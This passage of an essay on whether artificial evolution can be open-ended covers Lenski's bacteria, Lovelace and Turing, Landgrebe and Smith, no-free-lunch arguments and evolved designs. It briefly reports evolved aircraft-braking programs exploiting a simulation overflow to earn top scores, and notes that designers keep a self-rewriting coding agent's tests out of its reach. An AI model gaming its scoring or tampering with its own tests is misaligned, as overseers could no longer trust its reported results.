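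### Artificial worlds that level off

Researchers agree much more about what artificial systems have achieved than about how to define open-endedness. Soros and Stanley had little doubt in 2014 that no algorithm had fully reproduced open-ended evolution. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau of complexity, and *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) finds that most fall short of the unbounded innovation seen in biology. Both studies use versions of Lenia, a simulated world in which lifelike patterns form and move.

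"Most" allows for exceptions such as Geb, and these are judgements about a field rather than the results of a standard test applied to every system. But the people making them are trying to build open-ended systems and would have good reason to announce a success.

Soros and Stanley doubted that a lack of time was the only problem. In the control runs of Chromaria, evolution stagnated because the creatures could not create new opportunities for one another. Hughes and colleagues blame AdA's plateau on the limited range of its tasks and the size of its neural network, both of which its designers chose. These cases suggest that designers' choices limit how much novelty a world can produce, unless its inhabitants can add to the world themselves.

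### Bacteria in a constant environment

Bacteria in a flask are a fairer comparison for these small worlds than the whole history of life. Richard Lenski, who also worked on the EQU experiment, has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* in nearly constant conditions. Each day, researchers move one hundredth of every culture into fresh liquid with a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic forced the team to freeze it.

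Frozen bacteria revive when thawed, so researchers can make them compete with their own descendants. The ratio of the two growth rates in a shared flask is the descendants' relative fitness. Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as one might expect if the bacteria were running out of possible improvements. In 2013, Wiser and colleagues compared two curves that both slow down in this way, using data from the first 50,000 generations. With *w* for fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* for generations, the best fits were:

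- hyperbolic: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)
- power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbolic curve can never rise above 1.7007. The power law has no ceiling, though it climbs very slowly:

| Generation | Fitness on the hyperbolic curve | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law fitted better and predicted later results from earlier ones more accurately. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested both curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions involving nine of the populations. Fitness rose by 5.1% on average between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law, which has no ceiling, had predicted 3.9%, and the hyperbolic curve 1.3%.

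*The stagnation paradox* points out that higher relative fitness does not mean that the bacteria grow faster on their own, and the evolved populations yield fewer cells than their ancestor when grown separately. The fitness curve also reveals little about how the mutations interact. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that very different assumptions about these interactions can all produce a slowing rise in fitness.

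Whether a population still seems to be improving can also depend on how fitness is measured. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) recalculated fitness in Lenski's experiment per daily cycle of growth instead of per generation. The long-term trend stayed the same, although the ranking of the twelve populations changed at almost every point in time. But in a hypothetical case they simulated, fitness per cycle levelled off early while fitness per generation kept rising.

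Rising fitness is also not the same as novelty. The most striking novelty in the experiment was that one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid all along and that the other populations still cannot use. Much as Stepney and Hickinbotham would predict, this innovation meant that the standard competitions no longer worked for that population, so Lenski and colleagues had to leave it out of their fitness comparison.

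The experiment therefore shows that improvement can last far longer than a levelling curve suggests, even in a small, unchanging environment. It does not show that improvement is endless, because although the new data count against a ceiling close to 1.70, no amount of data could rule out a higher one. Lenski and colleagues conclude only that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time".

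The same limit applies to every system, because all the definitions of endlessness refer to an infinite future. Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition covers every later time, and Bedau and colleagues define "unbounded" by what happens as time goes to infinity. Their fossil data span less than 600 million years, so even life's place in class 3 is an extrapolation. Nobody can prove that life's evolution is endless, so it would be unreasonable to demand that proof for a machine process. Researchers can still compare how long each process has kept producing novelty, and on that measure life is far ahead of any artificial world so far.

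## What people supply to an evolving machine

People designed Tierra, Avida and Chromaria, started every run and supplied the electricity. Critics of machine evolution have long argued from such facts that a machine has no impetus of its own, and that whatever seems to drive it comes from the people who build and run it.

### From Lovelace to Samuel

The best-known version comes from Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, a remark that the mathematician Alan Turing later tried to answer. Lovelace was warning her readers against exaggerated hopes for one machine. She also pointed out that people could give the engine a problem they hadn't worked through, as long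 as they knew which operations to order. So even on her account, the engine might use a method people supplied to produce an answer they had never seen.

By 1960 it was a popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine which people have not put into it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limits. One of his examples was a program that learned to play checkers. The programmer gave it a list of things to consider, such as how many pieces it had and how freely they could move, with a numerical weight for each. Now and then the program stopped playing, reviewed its past games and worked out which weights were associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours it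 could beat the person who had programmed it.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of this kind, drew the opposite conclusion in a reply to Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

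Samuel's argument depends on a broad meaning of "subsidiary". The weights in the checkers program followed from his rules and the games it had played, but he did not know the best weights beforehand, or he could have typed them in. If "subsidiary" only means that the behaviour followed from the rules, Samuel is right about every program that works properly, including Tierra. Tierra's parasites followed from Ray's rules, but that does not mean Ray intended them. Samuel's exception for malfunctions is also awkward, because a copying error is a fault in most programs, but the designers of Tierra and Avida included copying errors deliberately, and selection kept the useful ones.

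A machine can also keep following its owner's goal after the owner no longer wants it. In another of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum production, and it keeps making bottles until the unsaleable stock bankrupts the business.

Wiener and Samuel had once agreed on the question of will. Samuel (1981) recalled a 1952 paper in which Wiener said that the danger of machines lay in human stupidity and not in any independent will, and he considered that conclusion still valid. But Samuel also expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do, so he evidently did not think a machine needed a will to do them well.

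### Turing's replies to Lovelace

In discussing Lovelace's remark, Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had seen no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, which does not mean that such a machine was impossible. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any digital machine that could think for itself.

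Another version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be sure that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Others say that a machine can never take people by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He blamed the objection on the mistaken assumption that someone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict what it would return for a number they had not tried.

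These replies work well against the claim that a programmer knows what a program will do. They do not show that a machine can manage without people, and Turing's own plan for a thinking machine gave people plenty of work. He proposed writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. Since the first attempt would probably be poor, the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution:

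| Evolution | Turing's experiment |
|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine |
| Mutation | Changes to the child machine |
| Natural selection | Judgement of the experimenter |

Turing expected his method to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can find the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help, rather than waiting for a lucky mutation. But the process would continue only while the experimenter was working.

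Turing thought the experimenter would have to tell the machine things in some language as well as judge it. He calculated roughly that the number of rewards and punishments limits how much a machine can learn from them alone. He still expected the experimenter to know little about what was going on inside the machine.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than Lovelace or Samuel. They argue that a machine could never have a will, whoever built it and however long it evolved. Their book on the subject came out in 2022, and the second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the same core argument. They give a short version of it in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, which amounts to this:

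1. People, like all organisms, are complex systems, and their intelligence and will depend on this.
2. A computer can run only algorithms, and every algorithm is a piece of mathematics.
3. Mathematics cannot model a complex system as a whole. It can capture only patterns that repeat consistently, such as the cycle of sleeping and waking.
4. Nobody can therefore program a machine to have a will.
5. Nor can a will evolve in a machine, because people can neither create an environment that mimics biological evolution nor emulate the hominids (early humans and their relatives) in which human intelligence evolved.

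Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. They contrast complex systems, such as the weather, the stock market and the human brain, with "logic systems" such as toasters, car radios and the solar system, whose behaviour people can predict from logic and the laws of physics. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a computer model of the mind to a weather forecast, which reproduces the weather only in part. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), faster computers would not help because they would still lack an adequate model to run.

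Landgrebe and Smith list seven features of complex systems. The one closest to the everyday idea of impetus is "drivenness". A driven system takes in energy and uses it up, so it never settles into equilibrium. Plants get their energy from the sun, and animals get theirs from plants and other animals. A refrigerator is driven too, but people supply its energy and can control it by cutting off the supply. A computer also gives off heat, but the heat has nothing to do with what people use the computer for.

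In a passage quoted by Hawley (2022) in *WHiP-The Philosophers*, Landgrebe and Smith write that living things produce their own energy-storing molecules, which allow them to survive and reproduce, whereas the drivenness of inanimate things "requires external energy supply and does not induce survival or reproduction". They think that even an archaeum, a very simple single-celled organism, cannot be modelled, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact in it and keep changing their properties.

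Living things and computers both need an outside supply of energy; a plant, for example, dies without light. The more important difference is that a living thing uses some of its energy to get more and some to maintain and copy its body, while ordinary computers do neither.

The third step, about the limits of mathematics, is the hardest to assess. Landgrebe and Smith need it to hold for all time to show that machines will *never* have a will. But in a passage Hawley quotes, they rule out only the mathematics "we can currently conceptualize", not mathematics that nobody has thought of yet.

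The fifth step needs its own defence, because evolution can produce things that nobody has modelled. Lenski and colleagues did not have to design the programs that evolved to perform EQU in Avida, and hominids evolved without a designer. This is why the claim about the environment matters. If "mimic" means recreating the conditions in which human beings evolved, Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody can do it. But evolution as such does not need those conditions, since it also occurred in Tierra, a world nothing like the Earth. Nobody knows which other environments, if any, could produce a will. No artificial world has come close, which is some support for Landgrebe and Smith, although all of these worlds have been tiny compared with the one in which people evolved.

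### Simon's replies

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, agrees that good models of complex systems can be very hard to find but doubts that they are impossible in principle. Even the motion of three bodies under gravity has no generally usable exact solution, yet good approximations were enough for NASA to hit one asteroid with a spacecraft and bring back material from another.

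His main reply is that "emulating" a complex system can mean either copying a particular system closely enough to predict what it will do, or making a new system of the same type. No model can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave the way hurricanes generally do. Similarly, Landgrebe and Smith may have shown that nobody can make a perfect digital copy of a particular person, but that would not rule out building a different system with human-level intelligence.

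Turing had used a similar argument about the differential analyser, a machine that calculated with continuously varying quantities rather than digits. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer for π. But it could pick 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 or 3.16 at random, with 3.14 the most likely, and an observer would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that intelligence involves coping with complex surroundings, such as the weather and the stock market, which computers cannot model well enough. Simon doubts that people cope with these so well themselves. Computers can have rough and often mistaken models too, so if such models are enough for people to cope, they are enough for computers.

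Simon admits that none of this proves anyone can build a machine with human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith could also make a weaker claim instead, that nothing will match human intelligence unless it has all seven features of a complex system. Simon is not convinced that intelligence requires them, and researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is. He also thinks digital systems can have these features. His examples are neural networks and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules based on their neighbours.

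| Feature | Meaning | Simon's digital example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | new elements and new interactions keep appearing | a neural network's weights change during training |
| Element-dependent interactions | different parts interact in different ways | different layers of a network do different jobs |
| Force overlay | several forces act at once | the Game of Life, seen from inside the simulation |
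| Non-ergodic phase space | the system does not spend time in its possible states in proportion to their number | training gets stuck in solutions that are only locally the best |
| Drivenness | a supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | the Game of Life, seen from inside the simulation |
| Context-dependence | the system's surroundings and its boundary with them keep changing | a language model takes the surrounding text into account |
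| Chaos | small differences at the start can become large ones | a tiny change can send training towards a different solution |

Some of these matches are looser than others. A language model responds to context, for example, but its designers fix the boundary between the model and its surroundings. Drivenness is the most doubtful case. Tierra may be a better example than the Game of Life, because its programs compete for processor time and use it to reproduce, somewhat as organisms use energy. But no program in Tierra can keep the electricity on. Simon's examples therefore count against the claim that digital systems cannot be complex, but not against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the machines depend on an outside supply.

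### The six contributions

Energy is only one of the things that people provide. When critics say that a machine's impetus comes from people, they may mean any of six contributions:

- *Start:* the first candidates or the first program, and the decision to run it.
- *Means:* the computer, the programming language and the rules by which candidates change and multiply.
- *Goal:* what counts as success.
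- *Material:* the facts, examples and tasks that the process works with.
- *Judgement:* the decision about how good each candidate is.
- *Upkeep:* electricity, repairs and the money to pay for them.

People can supply an evolving program with a goal or with judgement, and the two are easy to confuse. A programmer who writes a fitness function states the goal once, and the program then judges every candidate itself. When William Latham used Mutator, he had to choose a shape at every step but never had to state what he wanted.

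The table below applies the list to four systems. The first is the toy problem of eight-bit strings, and the second is Tierra. The third is a Go program that starts with no skill and learns by playing against itself, without studying human games. The fourth is a coding agent that uses a frozen language model to write code, including changes to its own code, and keeps the changes that help it with a set of programming tasks.

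| | Eight-bit strings | Tierra | Self-play Go program | Self-rewriting coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | four random strings | one handwritten program | an untrained neural network | a handwritten first version |
| Means | computer; rules for selection, recombination and mutation | virtual computer; language of 32 instructions; bit flips; the reaper | computer; design of the network; methods of search and learning | computer; frozen language model; programming tools |
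| Goal | as many ones as possible | none | winning at Go | completing the tasks |
| Material | almost none | the ancestor's code | the rules of Go | the human text and code behind the model; the tasks |
| Judgement | the program counts the ones | nobody scores the programs; they survive or not | the program applies the rules of Go | the program runs tests that people wrote or chose |
| Upkeep | people | people | people | people |

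People provide the start, the means and the upkeep in all four cases, but the other rows vary in ways that a single scale from "dependent" to "independent" would hide. Tierra has no goal, although Ray's rules about processor time and removal affected which programs did well. The Go program needs very little material because it produces its own games. The coding agent relies on far more human material than the others, even though it may look the most independent because it can rewrite itself.

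None of the four relies on a person to judge the candidates one by one. People did that work beforehand by writing rules or tests, except in Tierra, where they didn't do it at all. It therefore matters whether people have to keep contributing or only had to contribute once.

### If everyone left

Suppose people start all four systems and then leave for good. The power stays on, nothing breaks, and no rule makes the programs stop.

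The strings would soon reach eight ones, the highest possible score. After that, mutation would keep damaging the best strings and selection would keep favouring the undamaged ones, without any further progress.

The Go program would keep improving for longer, though only at Go and not at other games such as chess. Every game ends with a result under the rules, so the program would always have a result to learn from and a well-matched opponent. It would level off when its network could not hold any more skill or when there was no better way to play.

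The coding agent could keep improving itself as long as some tasks remained unsolved and the tests could distinguish better versions from worse ones. It would stall once it had completed every task, or once its frozen model could no longer produce a change that helped. If its designers had required a person to approve every change, it would stall at the first one, just as Mutator would wait for ever with nine shapes on the screen.

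Tierra has no goal and does not wait for human input. If Ray left, its programs would go on copying themselves and competing as before. They might still stop producing anything new, as most artificial worlds have, but that would happen with or without him.

Turing compared Lovelace's idea of a machine, one that needs constant prompting, to an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) that is too small to sustain a reaction. A neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows by itself. Turing wondered whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this sense, so that one idea would lead to more and more. He did not claim that the comparison proved anything, but it shows that a process started from outside can continue without further prompting.

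The same thought experiment can be applied to living things. If the researchers abandoned Lenski's bacteria, the daily transfers to fresh liquid would end, and the bacteria would use up their glucose within about a day and stop growing. They would need people sooner than the programs in Tierra would if their computer stayed on, yet nobody doubts that the bacteria have evolved.

If the power fails as well, all four computer systems stop at once. Even with power, their chips and disks would eventually wear out. The programs in Tierra can copy their own instructions but cannot make the memory that holds them, whereas a bacterium builds its whole cell from chemicals around it. This dependence on people for power and hardware is the strongest part of Landgrebe and Smith's case, but it applies to computers as people have built them. It does not show that nobody could build a machine that collected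 its own energy and made its own parts.

### Whether a supplied goal can become the machine's own

Some people object that these systems have no goals of their own, even if they can run unattended. A common reply is that people didn't choose their drives either. Evolution gave them hunger and fear, and parents and teachers added other drives. An article in Creative Computing (1977) similarly assumes that people have a kind of program. It predicts that a computer able to think would have a program that responded to its surroundings, diagnosed its own failures and changed itself to do better.

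Landgrebe and Smith's own account of animals gives this reply some support. They regard crows and rabbits as intelligent, though they think nonhuman animals' goals are always instinctive. If a crow can be intelligent without having chosen its goals, a machine cannot be ruled unintelligent merely because its goals came from somewhere else.

The usual answer is that people have made their drives their own, in that they can weigh one against another and sometimes refuse to follow either. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a party guest who wants a chocolate éclair but also wants to lose weight. People even act against the effects that led evolution to favour their drives, as when they use contraception. The Go program can discover new ways to win, but it cannot decide to prefer an elegant defeat. The coding agent can change its methods, but its designers normally keep the tests out of its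 reach.

Human and machine goals also differ in origin. Evolution had no intentions, so nobody planned human drives, whereas a machine's goal usually begins as some person's. This difference is probably the best defense of Samuel's view. But shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, and a dog that rounds up sheep is still following its own urge, so a goal can begin as somebody else's and become the animal's. Knowing who wrote a machine's program does not settle the harder question of whether the machine can *want* anything, as a dog does.

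All four systems depend on people, but much of that dependence is on work already done. People built the machines and wrote the first programs, and in three of the four systems they also set a goal. Those contributions remain when the people leave, although a process may reach the limit of what it can do with them. People must continue to provide upkeep, however, and also judgement where the designers left it to a person, as Latham did.

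## Whether the fitness function already contains the answer

The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski and the electrical engineer Robert Marks make the most exact version of the claim that evolving machines depend on people. They argue that an evolutionary search succeeds only because its designer put information about the solution into it, often through the fitness function. Mind Matters (2025), a website that supports their view, compares this to an Easter egg hunt in which someone helps the searcher by calling out "warmer" and "colder", which requires knowing where the egg is. Dembski and Marks try to measure how much such hints help, starting from a theorem that their critics also accept.

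### The no-free-lunch theorem

No search program is better than any other if one averages over all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for problems in which every candidate has a score and the program looks for a good one. In symbols, with both sums running over every possible problem *f*:

∑ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = ∑ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

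Here *a* and *b* are any two search programs, *m* is the number of candidates tested, and *d* is the list of their scores in the order found. P is the probability of finding exactly that list. Because the two sums are equal, any measure of success based on the scores, such as the best one found, has the same average for both programs.

To see why, suppose three candidates, X, Y and Z, each score either 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. One program tests X and then Y. Another tests X, then Y if X scored 1 or Z if X scored 0. Each program gets each of the four possible pairs of scores on exactly two of the eight problems. The second program gains nothing by reacting to X's score, because knowing that score doesn't help predict Y's or Z's.

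The theorem assumes a finite number of candidates and counts only tests of new ones. Its most important assumption is that the average gives every possible problem equal weight. Under that assumption, a program that always moves to worse candidates finds the best one as quickly, on average, as a program that always moves to better ones.

On a single problem, the differences can be large. The earlier toy problem had 256 possible strings. By a formula in Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, any program that never repeats a test needs 128.5 tests on average to find the best string, across all problems with a single best string. But when the score is the number of ones, a program can start from eight zeros, flip one random bit at a time and keep only the improvements. It needs about 22 flips on average, even though it sometimes repeats a test, because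 each flip reveals whether that bit was right. Shuffling the 256 scores among the strings at random would remove this advantage.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that how well a search performs depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. He treats the equal weighting of all problems as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. But he warns that showing that real problems are not equally weighted does not justify any particular method, since a different set of problems might favour the opposite one. Dembski and Marks are therefore right that a successful search must suit its problem, but the dispute is about where the match comes from.

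### Active information and the weasel

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), Dembski and Marks define three quantities using the probability *p* that a blind search succeeds and the probability *q* that the actual search succeeds.

- *Endogenous information*, −log₂ *p*, is the difficulty of the problem for a blind search.
- *Exogenous information*, −log₂ *q*, is the difficulty that remains for the actual search.
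- *Active information* is the first minus the second, or log₂(*q*/*p*).

All three are measured in bits, and each bit of active information doubles the chance of success. One of their examples is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. A blind searcher who tries eight of the 100,000 combinations has a 0.00008 chance of opening it. A searcher who knows that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to choose from, so eight tries give a chance of 0.00256. That is 32 times as high, so the tip is worth 5 bits, one for each wheel. A false tip can make the search worse than blind guessing, in which case its active information is negative.

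They use the term *conservation of information* for the principle that no search beats a blind one on average without information specific to the problem. They conclude that nobody should describe evolutionary algorithms as creating new information.

Their best case is a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). It starts with 28 random characters and makes copies with occasional errors. It then keeps the copy most similar to a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and repeats the process. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. A random guess therefore has about a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of being right, which is equivalent to 28 × log₂ 27 ≈ 133 bits. Dawkins's program found the line in 43 generations on its first run.

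Dembski and Marks analyse a variant that locks each correct letter in place and replaces the rest at random. Their formulas give these figures for 100 tries, alongside those for the lock:

| | Chance for a blind search | Chance with help | Endogenous | Exogenous | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock, eight tries, digits known to be even | 0.00008 | 0.00256 | 13.6 bits | 8.6 bits | 5.0 bits |
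| Weasel, 100 tries, correct letters locked | 8 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.52 | 126.5 bits | 0.9 bits | 125.6 bits |

In this example, the help comes from the programmer. All 133 bits are in the target phrase, which Dawkins typed into the program, and the fitness function compares every copy with that phrase. Dawkins called the program misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant target. He wanted to show how much faster selection is when it builds on earlier successes than when it starts afresh each time, and for that purpose it didn't matter that the program contained the answer.

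### Why real problems are not random ones

In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, Dembski used the theorem against Darwin's theory. If no search does better than blind search on average, he argued, natural selection could not have found anything as complex as an animal unless someone had fitted the search to the problem.

In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, the mathematician Häggström replied that giving every possible problem equal weight is the same as choosing the fitness of each candidate separately at random. The theorem then amounts to little more than the fact that, when a well-shuffled deck lies face down, no method of turning over cards finds the ace of spades faster than any other.

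In real organisms, similar DNA sequences tend to have similar fitness, so a small improvement can lead to a region with more improvements. If fitnesses were assigned at random, changing one letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as putting together a whole new genome at random, which would almost certainly not produce a living creature. Häggström points out that, given the human mutation rate, nobody would be alive in such a world. He sees nothing mysterious in similar sequences having similar fitness, since similar causes usually have similar effects.

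Felsenstein and English (2015) reach a similar conclusion with a simple model in *Fitness surfaces and searches*. They imagine a creature with 1,000 letters of DNA. Each letter can be one of four bases, so there are 3,000 ways to change a single letter. At each step the creature moves to the fittest of these 3,000 neighbours if that neighbour is fitter than its present sequence. One step from a random sequence is about 3,001 times as likely to find the best sequence as a random guess, because it succeeds if the creature starts at the best sequence or at any of its neighbours.

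That chance is still tiny, but evolution does not have to find the best sequence. English also simulated the creature in a world where every sequence had a random fitness, about the worst case for it. The creature typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences. Felsenstein and English say that ordinary physics makes the real situation much better. Distant things interact only weakly, so the effects of two mutations usually combine in a fairly predictable way.

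Igel and Toussaint show that a little regularity is enough for the theorem to fail. When all the problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds only if every way of shuffling the scores among the candidates produces another problem in the set. Excluding problems with the largest possible jump in score between neighbours breaks this condition, because some shuffles would create such a jump. They add that one method can then beat another, though not necessarily by much.

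### Where the help comes from

Dembski and Marks answer this in *The Search for a Search* by asking where a successful search gets its assistance. If physics makes fitness regular, then physics is the source of the active information, and one can ask how the universe came to have such helpful laws.

They also argue that finding a good search is itself a search. As Felsenstein and English summarise a later version of the argument, at most a fraction *p*/*q* of all possible searches succeed with probability *q* or more. For the lock, *p*/*q* is 1/32, so picking a search that good at random would require at least 5 bits of information, as much as the tip provided. Dembski says natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information". The Mind Matters article *Can computers simply evolve greater intelligence?* applies the same idea to Avida's digital organisms and concludes that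 the researchers only moved the design from the organisms to their environment.

Dembski and Marks write in defence of intelligent design, the view that complex living things must be the work of an intelligent designer. Dembski has been affiliated with the Discovery Institute, the main organisation behind it, and in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009) he presented the paper on active information as support for intelligent design. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he later proposed that conservation of information is a law of nature that rules things out, as the second law of thermodynamics does. This background explains why Dembski and Marks care so much about where the help ultimately comes from, but it doesn't make their mathematics wrong.

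Felsenstein and English leave the origin of physical laws to cosmologists. They also object to the pool from which Dembski and Marks draw their searches, because it includes searches that ignore fitness and others that prefer the least fit. Any process that moves towards fitter neighbours is very rare in such a pool, so it counts as having a lot of active information even if nobody chose it.

The appeal to physics weakens the original claim as it applies to machines. If the laws of physics can supply the help, it need not have come from the programmer. Active information then measures how far a search beats chance, whatever the reason, rather than how much people contributed.

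The theorem also applies to people. In Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020), the programmer Jonathan Bartlett applies it to a program that evolved machine-learning methods from basic mathematical operations. He argues that no search is good at everything, so success on a few problems does not justify expecting success on broader ones. But Wolpert applies the same mathematics to scientists. A scientist whose theories predict experiments better than a colleague's in some possible universes will do worse in the others. People are not good at every possible problem, and a machine would not need to be in order to surpass them.

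### Listing an answer and recognising one

The weasel program's fitness function contains the answer, which is the target phrase. Other fitness functions can check an answer without containing it. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A program can test any pair by multiplying, and the programmer does not need to know that the answer is 83 and 97. If the product is hundreds of digits long, a computer can still check a proposed pair almost instantly, even if nobody knows how to find the right pair in a reasonable time.

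In one sense the test contains the answer, since no other pair passes it. But, as Turing pointed out, people who know a fact do not automatically know everything that follows from it.

Active information does not capture this difference well. One of the two factors must be smaller than the square root of 8,051, which is just under 90, so a program can find it by trying every number from 2 to 89. A single blind guess has a 1 in 88 chance of being right, while the program is certain to succeed. Dembski and Marks count repeated tries as a source of active information, so by their measure the program has about 6.5 bits, although nobody gave it a hint about the factors. If the blind search is also allowed 88 different tries, as in their treatment of the lock, the active information is zero, but the program has still found factors that its author may not have known.

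A test that can identify the right answer may still be useless for evolution, which also needs a measure of whether candidates are getting closer. Suppose the task is to find the factors of 8,051, which is 83 times 97. Multiplying 61 by 132 gives 8,052, which misses by only one, but neither number is close to a factor. Multiplying 83 by 96 misses by 83, though 83 is one of the factors. A fitness function that rewarded products close to 8,051 would therefore lead the search astray.

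Avida's test for EQU also detected a correct answer without guiding programs towards one, which is why EQU never evolved without rewards for simpler functions. The designers made a real contribution by adding those rewards, as Mind Matters maintains, but the rewards did not contain the answer either.

### A circuit and an antenna

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using a chip whose connections a computer can rearrange. Thompson supplied the chip, the two tones and a fitness function that rewarded a large difference between the circuit's average output voltages for them. He also limited evolution to 100 of the chip's cells, whose settings took 1,800 bits to describe. He did not supply a circuit design or a clock, which engineers would normally use to time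 the waves.

The population began as 50 random strings of bits. After about 5,000 generations, the best circuit gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other. Many of the 100 cells played no part. A few others had no connection through which they could affect the output but were still necessary, apparently because they physically influenced their neighbours in some way. The circuit also worked less well at different temperatures or on another part of the chip.

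Thompson could not have written this solution into the fitness function, because he could not fully explain it even afterwards. Nobody can calculate its endogenous information either, because nobody knows how many of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible settings would work. His choice of chip mattered a great deal, but the circuit also depended heavily on the physics of that particular piece of silicon, which he had not designed.

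*Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) describes an evolved antenna used on NASA's ST5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006. The engineers specified the radio frequencies, the directions in which the antenna had to work and the space it could occupy. They also wrote a set of building instructions, such as adding a length of wire or turning a corner, and simulated each design's performance with existing software. Evolution produced an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip. In tests on a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional design made for the same mission.

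Dembski and Marks also use an antenna evolved at NASA as an example in *Evolutionary Informatics*. They list the engineers' jobs as creating a model with adjustable parameters, deciding how to measure fitness and searching the possibilities. This list fairly describes what people contributed, and it does not include the antenna's shape. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the ST5 team revised the requirements and evolved a new design in about a month. People still set the goal, but they did not have to work out the new shape themselves.

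### Surprises

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories, chosen from 90 submissions, of evolution doing something researchers did not expect. The collection cannot show how often such surprises happen, and surprise depends on what the researcher expected. Even so, it is useful evidence against the claim that people get out only what they knowingly put in.

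In one story, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands. He supplied a simulation of the landing and a fitness function that penalised excessive force on the aircraft. Some of the evolved programs applied so much force that the simulation could not store the number and recorded it as zero. These programs received excellent scores for landings that would have destroyed a real aircraft. Feldt had accidentally put this loophole into the simulation. The result was new to him but useless for his purpose, and a person had to recognise that it was useless.

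In a case with a more useful outcome, a team evolved ways of walking for a simulated six-legged robot, so that a real one could switch to another gait if it was damaged. They supplied the robot's body, a range of possible leg movements and a measure of speed. The program sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest of each kind. The team assumed the robot could not walk if its feet never touched the ground, but evolution found a gait in which it turned over and walked on its elbows.

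## Systems that set their own goals and tasks

People decided what Thompson's circuit and NASA's antenna had to do, and evolution found a way to do it. Tierra had no goal, but an engineer could not have used it to design an antenna. Several groups have tried to combine the advantages of both approaches in programs that solve hard problems without being given a goal. Some of these programs also generate the problems they solve.

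### Searching for novelty

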